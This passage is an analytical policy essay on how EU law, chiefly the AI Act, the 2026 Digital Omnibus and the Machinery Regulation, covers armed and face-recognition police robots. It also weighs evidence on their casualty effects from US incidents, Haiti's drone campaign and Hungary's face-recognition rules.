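Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes purely military, defence and national security uses, whether the user is a public body or a company. It does not mention the police, and *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, makes clear that the Act covers policing. If a police force borrows a military system for law enforcement, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. The Act also applies to a system that a company sells for both military and police purposes.

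The AI Act therefore covers all three machines when police use them for ordinary policing. A force might avoid the Act by calling an operation a matter of national security, and governments and courts disagree about what counts as one. Apart from that, supporters of exemptions are right that the Act has no general exclusion for the police.

### The exclusion of police machines from safety law

The European Union's law on machine safety does not cover weapons, or machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, requires manufacturers to assess a machine's risks, design it to meet a list of safety requirements and declare with a CE mark that it does. The Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 with no transition period, according to Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.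 Until then a 2006 directive applies, with much the same exclusions.

That excludes the gas robot. Under the Regulation, its maker does not have to show that the robot stops before it runs someone over, or that the launcher cannot go off by accident. A sensible police force would put such requirements in the purchase contract, but EU machinery law doesn't require this.

The armed dog starts out inside the Regulation because its maker designed it for factories. The European Commission, the EU's executive, said in its guide to the 2006 directive that ordinary machines remain covered when police use them. It is less clear what happens once police add the launcher. Anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a machine has to assess its safety again, as a manufacturer would. For a change to count, all of the following must be true:

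- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

A tear gas launcher creates a new hazard, but fitting a light one would not be a substantial modification if the dog needed no new guards and no stronger frame. Fitting a heavy launcher that could tip the dog over when it fired probably would be.

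If the change did count, the police force would become the manufacturer, since the Regulation also covers people who build machines for their own use. The force could reply that it had constructed a machine specially for police purposes, and that the Regulation excludes such machines. The exclusion probably depends on what the machine was originally designed for, but a force that rebuilt the dog extensively would have a reasonable argument. Even if the Regulation still applied, it would mostly cover the dog and not the launcher, which is a weapon. An inspector could ask whether the dog still stops when someone steps in front of it, but probably not whether it fires gas at the right person.

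European Union law gives police an odd incentive to order purpose-built robots rather than convert commercial ones. A force that converts a commercial robot may have to prove that the result is safe, but a force that orders a purpose-built police robot does not.

Armed drones fall into a similar gap. The Machinery Regulation does not cover aircraft, and the EU's aviation safety law covers aircraft doing police work only if a member state chooses to apply it.

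### How safety law can make a robot's software high-risk

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems. Their makers must manage risks, test for accuracy, keep technical records, build in logging and design the systems so that people can oversee them. A system can count as high-risk through product-safety law or because its use is listed as sensitive.

Article 6(1), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, sets out the product-safety route. It applies when the AI system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU safety laws listed in the Act, and that law requires an independent body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

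The gas robot does not meet the first condition because machinery law excludes it. The EU's radio equipment law is also on the list, and a police robot usually has a radio link, but that law excludes equipment used exclusively for public security or criminal law enforcement.

The armed dog might meet both conditions. The Machinery Regulation requires an independent assessment when a safety function depends on machine learning that lets the system's behaviour evolve. Software that learns to recognise people and stops the dog before it hits them would need this assessment and would be high-risk.

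The software that fires the launcher is harder to classify. The definition of a safety component, as amended in 2026, includes any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons". The firing software seems to meet it, since a failure could cause the launcher to gas a bystander. But the component must also belong to a product that machinery law covers, and that law excludes the launcher as a weapon. A court would probably treat the collision software as high-risk and the firing software as outside Article 6(1).

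The dog's radio would not change this, because the omnibus added a rule that a product does not count if it needs independent assessment only for risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

### The list of police uses leaves out force

The other route is Annex III, a list of uses that the Act treats as high-risk. Point 6 covers the police. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* gives five police uses of AI:

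- assessing someone's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- working as a lie detector or similar tool
- evaluating how reliable evidence is
- assessing someone's risk of offending or reoffending
- profiling people during an investigation

None of them involves physical force, and the omnibus did not amend Annex III. Software that decides when to fire tear gas at a person is therefore not high-risk merely because police use it for force. Its maker does not have to manage its risks, log its decisions or make it possible for an officer to intervene. The police do not have to assess its effect on fundamental rights or register it. They still have to obey the Act's bans, such as the one on most live biometric identification. They also have to support "AI literacy" among the staff who use the robot. The omnibus weakened this duty, and they need not guarantee that any officer reaches a particular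 level.

A robot that decides someone is about to attack is arguably assessing that person's risk of offending, which is on the existing list of high-risk uses, but the Commission seems to read the list narrowly. *Law Enforcement*, a page of examples from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, concludes that a robot or drone that scans a crime scene for armed people, weapons and other hazards is not high-risk on that basis alone, because it evaluates a place and not a particular person. The page also excludes software that detects weapons, raised arms or a fighting stance. In these examples the software gives information to officers, so the Commission might take a different view of a robot that acted on the information itself. The Commission's guidance also does not bind the courts.

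A better argument for classing an armed police robot as high-risk comes from another part of Annex III, which covers emotion recognition. The Act defines this as inferring people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, which includes data about how they behave. A robot that concluded from a man's face or gait that he meant to attack could fall under this definition. The result would be perverse, though, because a robot that fired at anybody who crossed a line on the ground, without trying to work out whether they were dangerous, would not be high-risk.

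Annex III also covers software that prioritises emergency calls for police dispatch. An AI system that assigns robots to calls could therefore be high-risk, even though the system that decides whom a robot gases is not.

The face-recognition dog's software, by contrast, is high-risk if its use is lawful at all, because Annex III lists remote biometric identification separately from the police uses. Under Article 14, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. If police set the dog to fire gas at people on the watchlist, it could not lawfully fire until two people had confirmed the match. However, EU or national law can exempt the police from this rule where legislators consider it disproportionate.

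If police buy a finished face-recognition product, its supplier has the duties of a provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market or into service. If police instead adapt the dog's own vision software to recognise faces, they become the provider. The dog's maker would then normally have to give them documents and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that buyers must not turn its software into a high-risk system. A company that forbids customers to arm its robots might well add such a clause.

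#### What would still apply to force

Data protection law may contain the closest thing in EU law to a rule on the use of force by autonomous police robots. A 2016 directive on police data forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention. If an autonomous robot films a man, classifies him as a threat and gasses him, the ban arguably covers its decision to gas him. But the directive was written for databases and risk scores, and the right to human intervention does little for the man if he can use it only after he has been gassed.

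The supporters' claim therefore holds for officers, who must still obey the law on police force whichever machine they send in, but it is much weaker for the machines themselves.

The gap would be fairly easy to close. The Commission can add uses to Annex III without a new act of parliament, if they fall in an area the annex already covers and are at least as risky as the uses already listed. Law enforcement is one of those areas, so the Commission could add AI systems that control or direct physical force against people. The change would take effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments objected.

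### What police are excused from when a system is high-risk

The Act relaxes several of the usual duties for high-risk police systems. This matters mainly for the face-recognition dog, because the other two machines have few duties to relax.

#### Urgent use before approval

A high-risk system normally has to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before anyone uses it. Under Article 46, a national market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces product rules, can for exceptional reasons such as public security allow a system into use before the assessment is finished. In an emergency, the text reproduced by activeMind.legal allows police to start using a system without that authorisation if there is a "specific, substantial and imminent threat to the life or physical safety" of people, or for exceptional reasons of public security. They must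 request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay.

If the regulator refuses, the police must stop using the system at once and discard its output. This remedy suits software that produces information, such as a list of face matches that police can delete, but it would work poorly for a weapon because nobody can reverse an injury.

Article 46 lets the police use a system without waiting for proof that it meets the Act's technical requirements, but the regulator may approve only a system that does meet them. The article also leaves the limits on live identification in place. This approach might answer the American police chiefs who complained that conditions get in the way during emergencies. A legislature could let a commander act first and make him justify the decision to an outside body the next day.

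#### Registration the public cannot see

Article 49 requires providers to register most of the high-risk systems in Annex III in an EU database, and public bodies that use these systems must register their use. Most of the database is public, but police, migration and border systems go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries in that section also leave out, for example, the description of the data and logic the system uses, and the police do not have to include a summary of their assessment of its effect on fundamental rights.

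A resident could not use the database to find out whether the local police had a robot dog with face recognition. Under California's rules on military equipment, by contrast, residents learn of a proposed armed robot before the police can buy it. The European arrangement gives information only to a regulator, so it depends heavily on the regulator's willingness to act.

#### Narrower duties to tell people

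Companies must normally tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. This duty does not cover systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, unless the public uses them to report offences. Organisations must also tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. For police, the 2016 data directive governs this second duty instead, and it lets states delay or withhold the information to protect an investigation.

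Police may also withhold "sensitive operational data" from the company that made the system. The Act defines this as data on police work whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. The rule is understandable, but it could make the machines less safe. If a robot dog repeatedly misidentified people during secret operations, its maker might never learn enough to fix the fault.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

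The European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). It took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026).

#### Later dates

The main rules for uses in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027. For systems that are high-risk because of product-safety law, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The official reason is that technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

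If a system is already on the market when the rules begin, they apply to it only after a significant change to its design, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A system counts as already on the market if the first unit of its model went on sale before the rules began. A police force could therefore buy a new copy of an old face-recognition system in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

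As of December 2026, none of the high-risk duties applies to any of the three machines. Article 46 has formally applied since August, but it has nothing to relieve police from until the main rules begin. The ban on live identification, with its exceptions, has applied since February 2025.

#### Machinery

Before the omnibus, AI in machinery would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation, and manufacturers had complained that the rules overlapped. The European Union has now moved machinery to Section B of the Act's first annex, where most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

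This change does not affect the gas robot, which was never high-risk through machinery law, but it may weaken the rules for the armed dog. The omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect, including risk management, human oversight by design and the reporting of serious incidents. The list omits Article 26, which sets the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems, such as assigning trained people to oversee them. The dog's maker will therefore have duties concerning its collision software, but the police force that uses the dog may have none under these rules.

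#### Oversight

The omnibus gave the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole power to supervise certain AI systems built on general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, when the same company or group makes both the model and the system. That power does not cover AI related to products under the listed safety laws, so national regulators still supervise the robot dog's collision software. The omnibus mentions an exception for systems that police provide, but the clause refers to a paragraph of the Act about financial institutions, which looks like a drafting mistake.

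If a police force buys an AI system from a company that the AI Office supervises, the office checks the company and a national regulator checks the police. When the office needs access to police data or systems, the national regulator has to help it.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality commissions, must now ask the market surveillance authority for documents produced under the Act. The authority must provide them without undue delay, obtaining them from the police if necessary. Rights bodies can still ask the police directly if other laws allow it, but those without that power depend on an authority that may have other priorities.

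### The drafters' reasons and the critics' objections

Recital 24 gives two main reasons for excluding armies and national security agencies from the Act. The EU's founding treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU has little power to regulate it. The recital also calls international law the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI and lethal force in military activities. Neither reason applies to the police, and the same recital keeps them within the Act.

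The treaties also leave law and order to the member states, which may be why the Machinery Regulation excludes police machines, though the Regulation gives no reason. Its stated reason for excluding weapons is to avoid legislating twice, since a separate directive covers firearms. However, that directive does not apply to weapons that police acquire under national law, so for police weapons there is often no second EU law to duplicate.

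The drafters probably left force out of Annex III because they thought of police AI as software that gives officers information. In introducing the police list, the AI Act Service Desk mentions surveillance, arrest and loss of liberty, but not injury. That view of police AI would have been natural when the Commission proposed the list in 2021, but it is a poor reason to leave the list unchanged now that companies are selling drones meant to incapacitate people.

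The reasons for these exemptions are urgency and secrecy. AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 130* justifies early use by the need to protect life and public security. Secrecy is a good reason to hide where and when police use a system, since a suspect could use that information to avoid it, but a much weaker reason to hide that a police force owns the system.

Civil liberties groups have made this complaint about the Act as a whole. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, and others objected in 2024 that the Act creates a separate and weaker set of rules for police, migration and national security authorities. Statewatch, which monitors European policing and borders, has criticised the secrecy around these systems, and CDT Europe, a digital rights organisation in Brussels, has objected to the breadth of the national security exclusion. They are right that people cannot challenge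 a system that affects them without knowing it exists. But their criticism has mostly concerned surveillance, and even a fully public register would not include the gas robot, because nobody has to register it. To require registration, the EU would first have to add the use of force to Annex III.

Leaving aside the law on police force itself, the three machines would have these duties once all the rules apply:

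| | Machinery law | High-risk under the AI Act? | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas robot | Does not apply | No, unless it infers people's intentions from biometric data | Police: obey the Act's bans and support staff AI literacy |
| Armed dog | Applies to the dog as sold; unclear once police arm it | Possibly, for software that prevents collisions; probably not for software that fires the launcher | Maker: machine safety rules, with AI requirements by August 2028. Police: as for the gas robot, and perhaps a new safety assessment after adding the launcher |
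| Face-recognition dog | As for the armed dog | Yes, for the face-recognition software | As for the armed dog, plus risk management, logging, human oversight, a fundamental rights assessment and non-public registration for the face-recognition software, and strict limits on live use |

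## Whether police robots reduce deaths and injuries

The dispute over exemptions depends heavily on whether police robots would lead to fewer injuries or more. Police chiefs predict fewer, because an operator who is out of danger can wait. Opponents of armed robots predict more, because police will confront people they would not have risked sending officers to arrest.

Both predictions could be correct at once. Suppose a department handles 100 stand-offs a year and uses force in 30 of them. It buys a robot that can deliver tear gas, its officers become more patient, and the number falls to 20. But having the robot also leads the department to confront another 100 people whom it would previously have left alone, and it uses force on 20 of them. Force per confrontation has fallen by a third, but the number of people subjected to force has risen from 30 to 40. A study limited to the original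 kind of stand-off would record the fall from 30 to 20 and leave out the 20 people in the new confrontations.

To find out whether robots reduce deaths and injuries, researchers would need a record of every confrontation, including those where police didn't use the robot, with injuries to officers, suspects and bystanders listed separately. They could then compare departments that bought robots in different years and see whether police use of force changed after each purchase. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for robots, although there is a good deal of research on SWAT teams, which police also adopted for rare emergencies.

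### The American incidents

For now, the American evidence is a handful of incidents, in all of which a person steered the robot.

Of these cases, Dallas is the only one in which the suspect died. On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an Army reservist, shot five police officers dead at a rally. Police negotiated with him for hours, then drove a bomb-disposal robot up to him and killed him by setting off about a pound of C4, a military explosive. According to a news agency report carried by KFYO, a Texas radio station, no American police department had done this before.

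A grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018, but its decision did not establish whether Johnson would have surrendered if they had waited. The transcripts of the negotiations would be the best evidence of that, but the authorities withheld them, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018).

The robot probably protected officers in Dallas, since anyone who rushed Johnson would have faced a man who had already killed five of their colleagues. Whether Johnson would have lived without the robot depends on what police would have done instead. He would probably still have died if they had stormed his position, perhaps along with some of them, but he might be in prison now if they had waited until morning.

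Police in Maine have carried out two explosive breaches with robots, and the one in Dixmont in June 2018 is better documented. Michael Grendell had held out in the house for most of a day before the explosion. Bangor Daily News (2018) reports that he then walked out of the dust. Police then shot him. He later sued and settled for $400,000, the most that Maine law allows, according to Bangor Daily News (2022).

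So the robot in Dixmont did not prevent a shooting. It may even have led to one by driving Grendell into the open, although he had been firing from the house for hours and police might have shot him anyway.

In Lubbock, Texas, a police robot released gas during a stand-off and then drove over a man. Without the robot, officers might have waited for the gas to work or gone in and shot him. A heavy machine can hurt someone even when unarmed, so the EFF wants a ban to cover ramming.

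The incident that most favours robots happened in Massachusetts in March 2024, when the State Police sent an unarmed Spot robot into a house in Barnstable where an armed man had barricaded himself. He shot the robot three times, and police later arrested him alive. If an officer had gone in first, those bullets might have hit a person. But this is evidence for using robots to look around, which almost every proposed ban would still allow. We can infer little from it about what would have happened if Spot had been armed.

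These incidents are also a poor sample, because they made the news for being dramatic. In 2015 police in San Jose, California, used a robot to take a telephone and a pizza to a man with a knife on a motorway bridge, and he gave himself up. Uses like that probably happen far more often than explosions do, and most leave no public record. People also don't hear about the arrests that police attempted only because they had a robot. Someone could select news reports to support either prediction.

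### Whether distance makes people readier to use force

A little laboratory evidence supports the opponents' prediction. In *Technologically facilitated remoteness increases killing behavior*, Rutchick and colleagues (2017) had people run a machine they believed was killing ladybirds. Those who ran it from a distance tried to kill more ladybirds than those in the room with it.

Killing an insect is very different from using force on a person, and a police operator has training, colleagues and a law to obey. A robot could also reduce the use of force by keeping the officer safe, since a frightened officer may fire sooner than a safe one. A police academy could test this fairly cheaply by putting some officers in a room with an actor playing the suspect, showing others the same scene through a robot's camera, and recording who used force and how soon.

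### Haiti's drone campaign

Police robots have killed far more people in Haiti than in all the American incidents combined. On 1 March 2025 a unit called the Task Force began attacking criminal gangs there with small drones carrying explosives. Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé created the unit, which combines Haitian police officers with contractors from Vectus Global. Erik Prince, the founder of the military contractor Blackwater, runs the company. Coto (2025) reported for the Associated Press that nearly 200 Vectus Global personnel would go to Haiti under a one-year deal.

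The explosive drones used against gangs in Haiti are remote-controlled, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have affected them. Each pilot wears a closed headset and sees the view from the drone until it explodes, according to Il Post's *La campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang di Haiti* (2026).

The Task Force works outside the normal oversight of the National Police, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* (2026). Amnesty International's *Haiti* calls on the authorities to say who operates the drones and under what legal framework. This secrecy limits both evidence and accountability, because there is no official account of whom each pilot was targeting or why.

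#### How Human Rights Watch counted the dead

Human Rights Watch (2026) counted 141 operations in Haiti up to 21 January 2026, in which at least 1,243 people were killed and 738 injured. The dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who were reportedly not gang members. Human Rights Watch based its count on attacks reported by organisations working in Haiti. It also interviewed residents and examined videos from social media, four of which it traced to the capital, Port-au-Prince.

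Those 60 people make up about 5% of the dead, but that figure is a minimum, and nobody has shown that the other 1,183 were all gang members, so it does not show that the pilots were careful. Even if the others were all gang members, the rules on police force would allow killing them only if they posed an imminent threat. Human Rights Watch saw footage of strikes on people who seemed to be threatening nobody, and it called some of the attacks apparently deliberate extrajudicial killings. Different rules would apply if Haiti were fighting a war, but whether it is remains disputed.

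The United Nations human rights office also counted 60 dead without gang ties over almost the same period, in a report that Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61* (2026) quotes. However, its total includes people shot from helicopters, and the office lists 13 children instead of 17. The totals probably match because both organisations used many of the same records, so they should not count as independent confirmations.

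Reports disagree about how many people died in even a single, much-discussed attack. On 20 September 2025, security forces sent two drones to a gang leader's birthday celebration in Simon Pelé, a poor district of Haiti's capital, according to *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), an inquiry by the Haitian human rights group RNDDH. Human Rights Watch says the strike killed nine people, three of them children. The Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, puts the toll at 15 civilians, including eight children.

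In June 2025, three months before that attack, the head of RNDDH said that the drones had killed 200 to 300 people and that his organisation had not recorded any civilian deaths (Small Wars Journal, 2025). A legislature that judged armed drones by those first months would have viewed them much more favourably than the later figures justify.

Il Post divides the deaths by the number of operations and concludes that each drone killed almost nine people, compared with about one in Ukraine. The figure of nine is probably too high, because one operation can involve several drones, as it did in Simon Pelé. *Inside Erik Prince’s secretive operation taking on Haiti’s gangs* (Isenberg, 2026) reposts a CNN report of over 2,000 strikes by October 2026, so the average drone must have killed far fewer than nine people.

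#### Drones compared with officers on the ground

Figures from the United Nations Integrated Office in Haiti (BINUH) come closer to testing the two predictions because they separate ground operations from air attacks. The table uses BINUH's *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) for January to March 2026 and its previous report for October to December 2025. The totals for air attacks are the figures for all security operations minus those for ground operations. Bystanders are people with no known link to a gang.

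| | Killed | Injured | Bystanders among the killed and injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025, drones and helicopters | 419 | 171 | 32 (5%) |
| October–December 2025, ground operations | 498 | 291 | 147 (19%) |
| January–March 2026, drones | 523 | 150 | 69 (10%) |
| January–March 2026, ground operations | 626 | 304 | 319 (34%) |

In both periods, bystanders made up a much smaller share of the victims of air attacks than of ground operations. This is the best evidence from Haiti for armed drones, and critics of the campaign seldom mention it. A pilot can watch a target for a while and call off the attack, whereas officers in a gunfight shoot back at once, and their bullets go through thin walls.

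The comparison has weaknesses, though. Some of the stray bullets that hit bystanders during ground operations may have come from the gangs. People killed by drone strikes in gang-controlled districts are also harder to identify, and an unidentified young man may be recorded as a gang member. BINUH admits its staff have limited access and cannot always establish the ages of the dead.

The table also shows no sign that drones replaced other kinds of force. Between the two periods, deaths from air attacks and deaths from ground operations both rose by about a quarter. If drones had let the police use less force on the ground, deaths there should have fallen, unless something else raised them. Air attacks were also more likely to kill the people they hit. In early 2026, drones killed more than three people for every one they injured, compared with about two in ground operations. Unlike police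 on the ground, the pilot of an explosive drone can't take prisoners.

Human Rights Watch's figures also show attacks becoming more frequent, from 29 between August and October 2025 to 57 between November and late January. Opponents would predict this increase once force becomes easy to use. But a government that thought it was winning might have increased its attacks whatever weapon it had.

The number of bystanders killed or injured by drones then fell, from 69 between January and March 2026 to nine, six of them children, between April and June, according to BINUH's *Haiti* (2026). For July to September, Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), a reprint of a United Nations news story, reports at least four people killed and ten injured in explosive-drone attacks. These figures appear to cover only bystanders, since security operations of all kinds killed at least 514 people in the same months, according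 to Xinhua's *UN documents 4,595 deaths from armed violence in Haiti* (2026). Il Post says the strikes have slowed recently because gangs have left some of the central districts where they were most often targeted.

#### Whether the strikes protected anyone

The government argues that it had no better way to stop the gangs. It hired Vectus Global to help recover territory, and in early 2026 armed groups still held about 90% of the capital. They kill on a scale that no American police force faces. Over three days in March 2026, one gang attacked 16 localities north of the capital and killed 95 residents, dragging some from their beds. Haitian police could not surround the killers and wait, as police in Maine can.

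Some evidence suggests that the strikes helped. The Global Initiative found that they forced gang leaders to keep moving and made daylight attacks harder. A Miami Herald report in the Star-Telegram said that security forces using drones were beginning to make tangible gains. In early 2026, BINUH recorded a sharp fall in killings by gangs in several districts of Port-au-Prince that they had left, and some clinics, schools and markets reopened. A cleric who has lived in Haiti for years told Il Post that drones had helped police capture a strategic mountain checkpoint near Kenscoff, south of the capital, and nodded with resignation when asked whether drones also did good things.

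But the police were also attacking on the ground in the same districts, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the drones. Some of the improvement was temporary. By the autumn of 2026, gang members had regained a foothold in Bel Air and La Saline, which security forces had cleared earlier in the year. The gangs adapted by fortifying buildings, digging shelters and surrounding their leaders with civilians. The Global Initiative noted in March 2026 that no major gang leader had been killed or arrested.

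The number of people killed in armed violence in Haiti has changed little. BINUH's quarterly figures add up to 5,626 deaths in 2024, before the campaign began, and 5,915 in 2025. At least 4,595 people died in the first ten months of 2026, which is a slightly lower rate. Supporters can reply that the gangs were growing stronger and would have killed many more people without the strikes. They may be right, but showing it would require comparing similar districts with and without drones.

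The campaign's effect on the safety of the police is also unclear. Four Haitian officers died in operations against gangs in the six months to March 2026, compared with the 2,066 people those operations killed. But explosive drones are dangerous to the people who handle them. One went off by accident at a police base in August 2025 and killed two officers, according to Reuters (2026). El Salvador sent troops with their own explosive drones in late October 2026, and three of its soldiers have died in a similar accident.

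Haiti is therefore a poor guide to how an American city would use an armed robot. But it does show that having a person steer every drone is not enough to keep deaths low, at least where a government sends pilots to kill and nobody investigates afterwards.

A better comparison may be available within Haiti. The Gang Suppression Force, a UN-authorised international force, uses drones only for reconnaissance, its spokesman told Il Post. The case for putting explosives on drones will look much weaker if this force can take and hold districts with fewer deaths than the Task Force, and stronger if it can advance only where the Task Force has struck first. To make that comparison possible, BINUH would have to report the two forces' operations separately. At present it counts the Gang Suppression Force's ground operations together with those of the Haitian police.

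## Whether narrow exceptions stay narrow

People who support an exemption with conditions are assuming that the conditions will last. The EFF expects police to stretch them, and both sides can find examples. The disagreement is easier to settle if widening means something that an outsider can check. An exception has widened if any of these things has happened since it began:

- Legislators or police have added new purposes.
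- More forces, or private companies, have started using it.
- Approval has become easier, because a less independent person can give it or weaker evidence is enough.
- Police started with milder weapons and moved on to stronger ones.

A legislature may have good reason to widen an exception, such as that it has worked well. But people who vote for a narrow exception should know how likely it is to become broad.

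### The European ban on live face recognition

The EU's AI Act bans police from live biometric identification in public places, whether the camera is on a pole, a drone or a robot dog. It then allows three purposes, set out in *Artikel 5 verboden AI praktijken*, a guide to the ban:

- searching for missing people or for particular victims of serious crimes such as abduction
- preventing a specific and serious threat to someone's life or safety, or a terrorist attack
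- finding people suspected of listed crimes, such as murder, with a maximum sentence of at least four years

Police need permission for each use from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start without it, but they must apply within 24 hours, according to the text reproduced in *Article 5 prohibited AI practices*. If permission is refused, they must stop at once and delete what they have collected. They must normally assess the effect on fundamental rights before using the system, and *Prohibited AI Practices* adds that each use needs limits of time, place and person. They may use the system only to confirm the identity of someone they are already looking for.

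The exceptions also have no effect in a country until its legislature adopts them by law, and it may adopt only some or none. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* reports that Irina Orssich of the EU's AI Office said, shortly before the ban took effect in February 2025, that governments may be stricter than the Act but not more relaxed. A government that wanted a fourth purpose would have to persuade the rest of the EU to amend the Act.

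Governments had already fought over the exceptions during negotiations on the Act. Biometric Update reports that two news organisations examined more than 100 documents and found that France had led a campaign for police exceptions, with support from Hungary and several other states.

The ban has two gaps that could make its exceptions easier to widen. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the ban covers only the use of live systems, so a police force may buy and install one. The ban also does not cover identifying people later from recordings. In EDRi's *The AI Act isn't enough* (2025), the Slovenian campaign group Danes je nov dan calls this distinction arbitrary, because police could identify everyone at a protest from the footage. The Act sets looser conditions for later identification, but these are among the high-risk rules that will not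 apply until December 2027.

### What Hungary did

Hungary expanded the permitted uses of face recognition in stages, according to the *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025) by Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee. A 2015 law allowed it in criminal investigations. In 2024 police gained the power to use it for petty offences punishable by imprisonment, and in April 2025 for all petty offences, including those that carry only a fine.

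The last step was part of a package aimed at Pride marches. The package banned any assembly that breached a 2021 law against showing homosexuality or transgender identity to children, and it made attending a banned assembly a petty offence with a fine of up to €500. *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Simon, Iwańska, Jakubowska and colleagues, 2025) points out that the new power also covers jaywalking, and that parliament passed the amendments within 24 hours without consulting the public. Marchers could not wear masks to avoid the cameras, because covering one's face at a demonstration is a crime in Hungary, punishable by up to a year in prison.

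None of the AI Act's three purposes covers attending a march, and Hungarian police do not need a judge's permission. The main legal doubt is whether their system counts as live. Officers send a central system a still image, which may come from their own video of a demonstration. The software compares it with photographs from sources such as identity cards, passports and driving licences, and returns the five closest matches. The police may pick a suspect from these.

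Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports that, according to a European Commission spokesperson, the law's legality depended on whether police identified people live or afterwards. Simon and colleagues argue that the identification is live, because officers can open a case on the spot and get matches within moments. They cite the Commission's guidelines, which treat identification as live unless the person has probably left the scene before being identified. That argument is convincing if police search for a face while the march is still going on, but the ban on live identification would probably not apply if they waited until the next day.

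#### Whether police used it

It is unclear whether Hungarian police used face recognition against Budapest Pride marchers. Temporary cameras went up along the route days before the march on 28 June 2025, and technicians took them down within an hour of its end. Telex's *Despite ban, Budapest Pride bigger than ever* (2025) reports that journalists who asked whether police had used face recognition got only a general statement that the police were following the law and investigating. The German broadcaster DW reports that authorities used face recognition to identify participants in advance, but does not say how it knows.

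An estimated 300,000 people marched. Nine days later, police announced they would take no action against any of them, saying the city council might have confused people by calling the march legal (Telex's *Police will not initiate proceedings against Budapest Pride participants* (2025)). Fining so many people would also have been very difficult. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union tried to find out how the system would work in practice, but the authorities refused to disclose even its accuracy rate. Police bodies said they collected no figures on wrongful identifications.

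Within months, police were applying the ban on assemblies more widely. In July 2025 they banned a gathering to celebrate human rights, partly because its organiser was gay and one of its speakers was trans. In September police in the city of Pécs banned a demonstration for World Animal Day because its organiser had close ties to the local Pride march, according to ILGA-Europe's *Hungary Assembly Act Timeline* (2026). Each new ban also widened the use of face recognition by letting police identify anyone who turned up.

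#### Whether anyone enforced the ban

No regulator or court appears to have enforced the AI Act's ban against Hungary. In March 2025 a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would not hesitate to defend EU law, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. Nearly 50 rights groups asked it to act before Budapest Pride in June, and campaigners were still asking in October (EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*). The Act's timing made enforcement harder, because the ban applied from February 2025 but the rules on penalties and national regulators started only in August, after the march.

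Hungary's supreme court overturned several police bans on a related march for lack of evidence, but on 20 June it upheld one and said it could not examine whether the decision violated the European Convention on Human Rights. In an earlier ruling, it had said the matter lay outside the jurisdiction of the EU's Court of Justice, according to *Hungary's Pride ban* (De Groot, 2025). Yet the European Court of Human Rights had ruled in 2023 that Russia breached the right to privacy when it used face recognition to find and arrest a peaceful protester.

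The policy weakened after Viktor Orbán's government lost the election in April 2026. That month the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case that began before the face recognition rules, that the 2021 law broke EU law. In June prosecutors dropped the charges against the organisers of the Budapest and Pécs marches, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee. Police then authorised and protected that year's Budapest Pride, although the ban was still law (PBS, *Tens of thousands march in the first Budapest Pride*). On 13 October parliament voted by 139 to 51 to remove the child protection law's passages on homosexuality and transgender identity (Ellerton 2026, *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Repeal the "Homo-Propaganda" Law*).

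That vote removed the main ground for banning Pride, but it did not by itself end the power to use face recognition for every petty offence. A later government might be able to use that power against a different kind of march.

Hungary therefore widened the purposes its rules allowed, with no requirement for independent approval. The AI Act's list of purposes did not change, but it gave marchers little protection because a government could legislate outside it for more than a year without penalty.

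### How SWAT teams became routine

American police began setting up special weapons and tactics (SWAT) teams in the 1960s to deal with snipers, hostage-takers and riots. Although these teams don't depend on robots, they show what can happen when police acquire a capability for rare emergencies without written rules on when they may use it.

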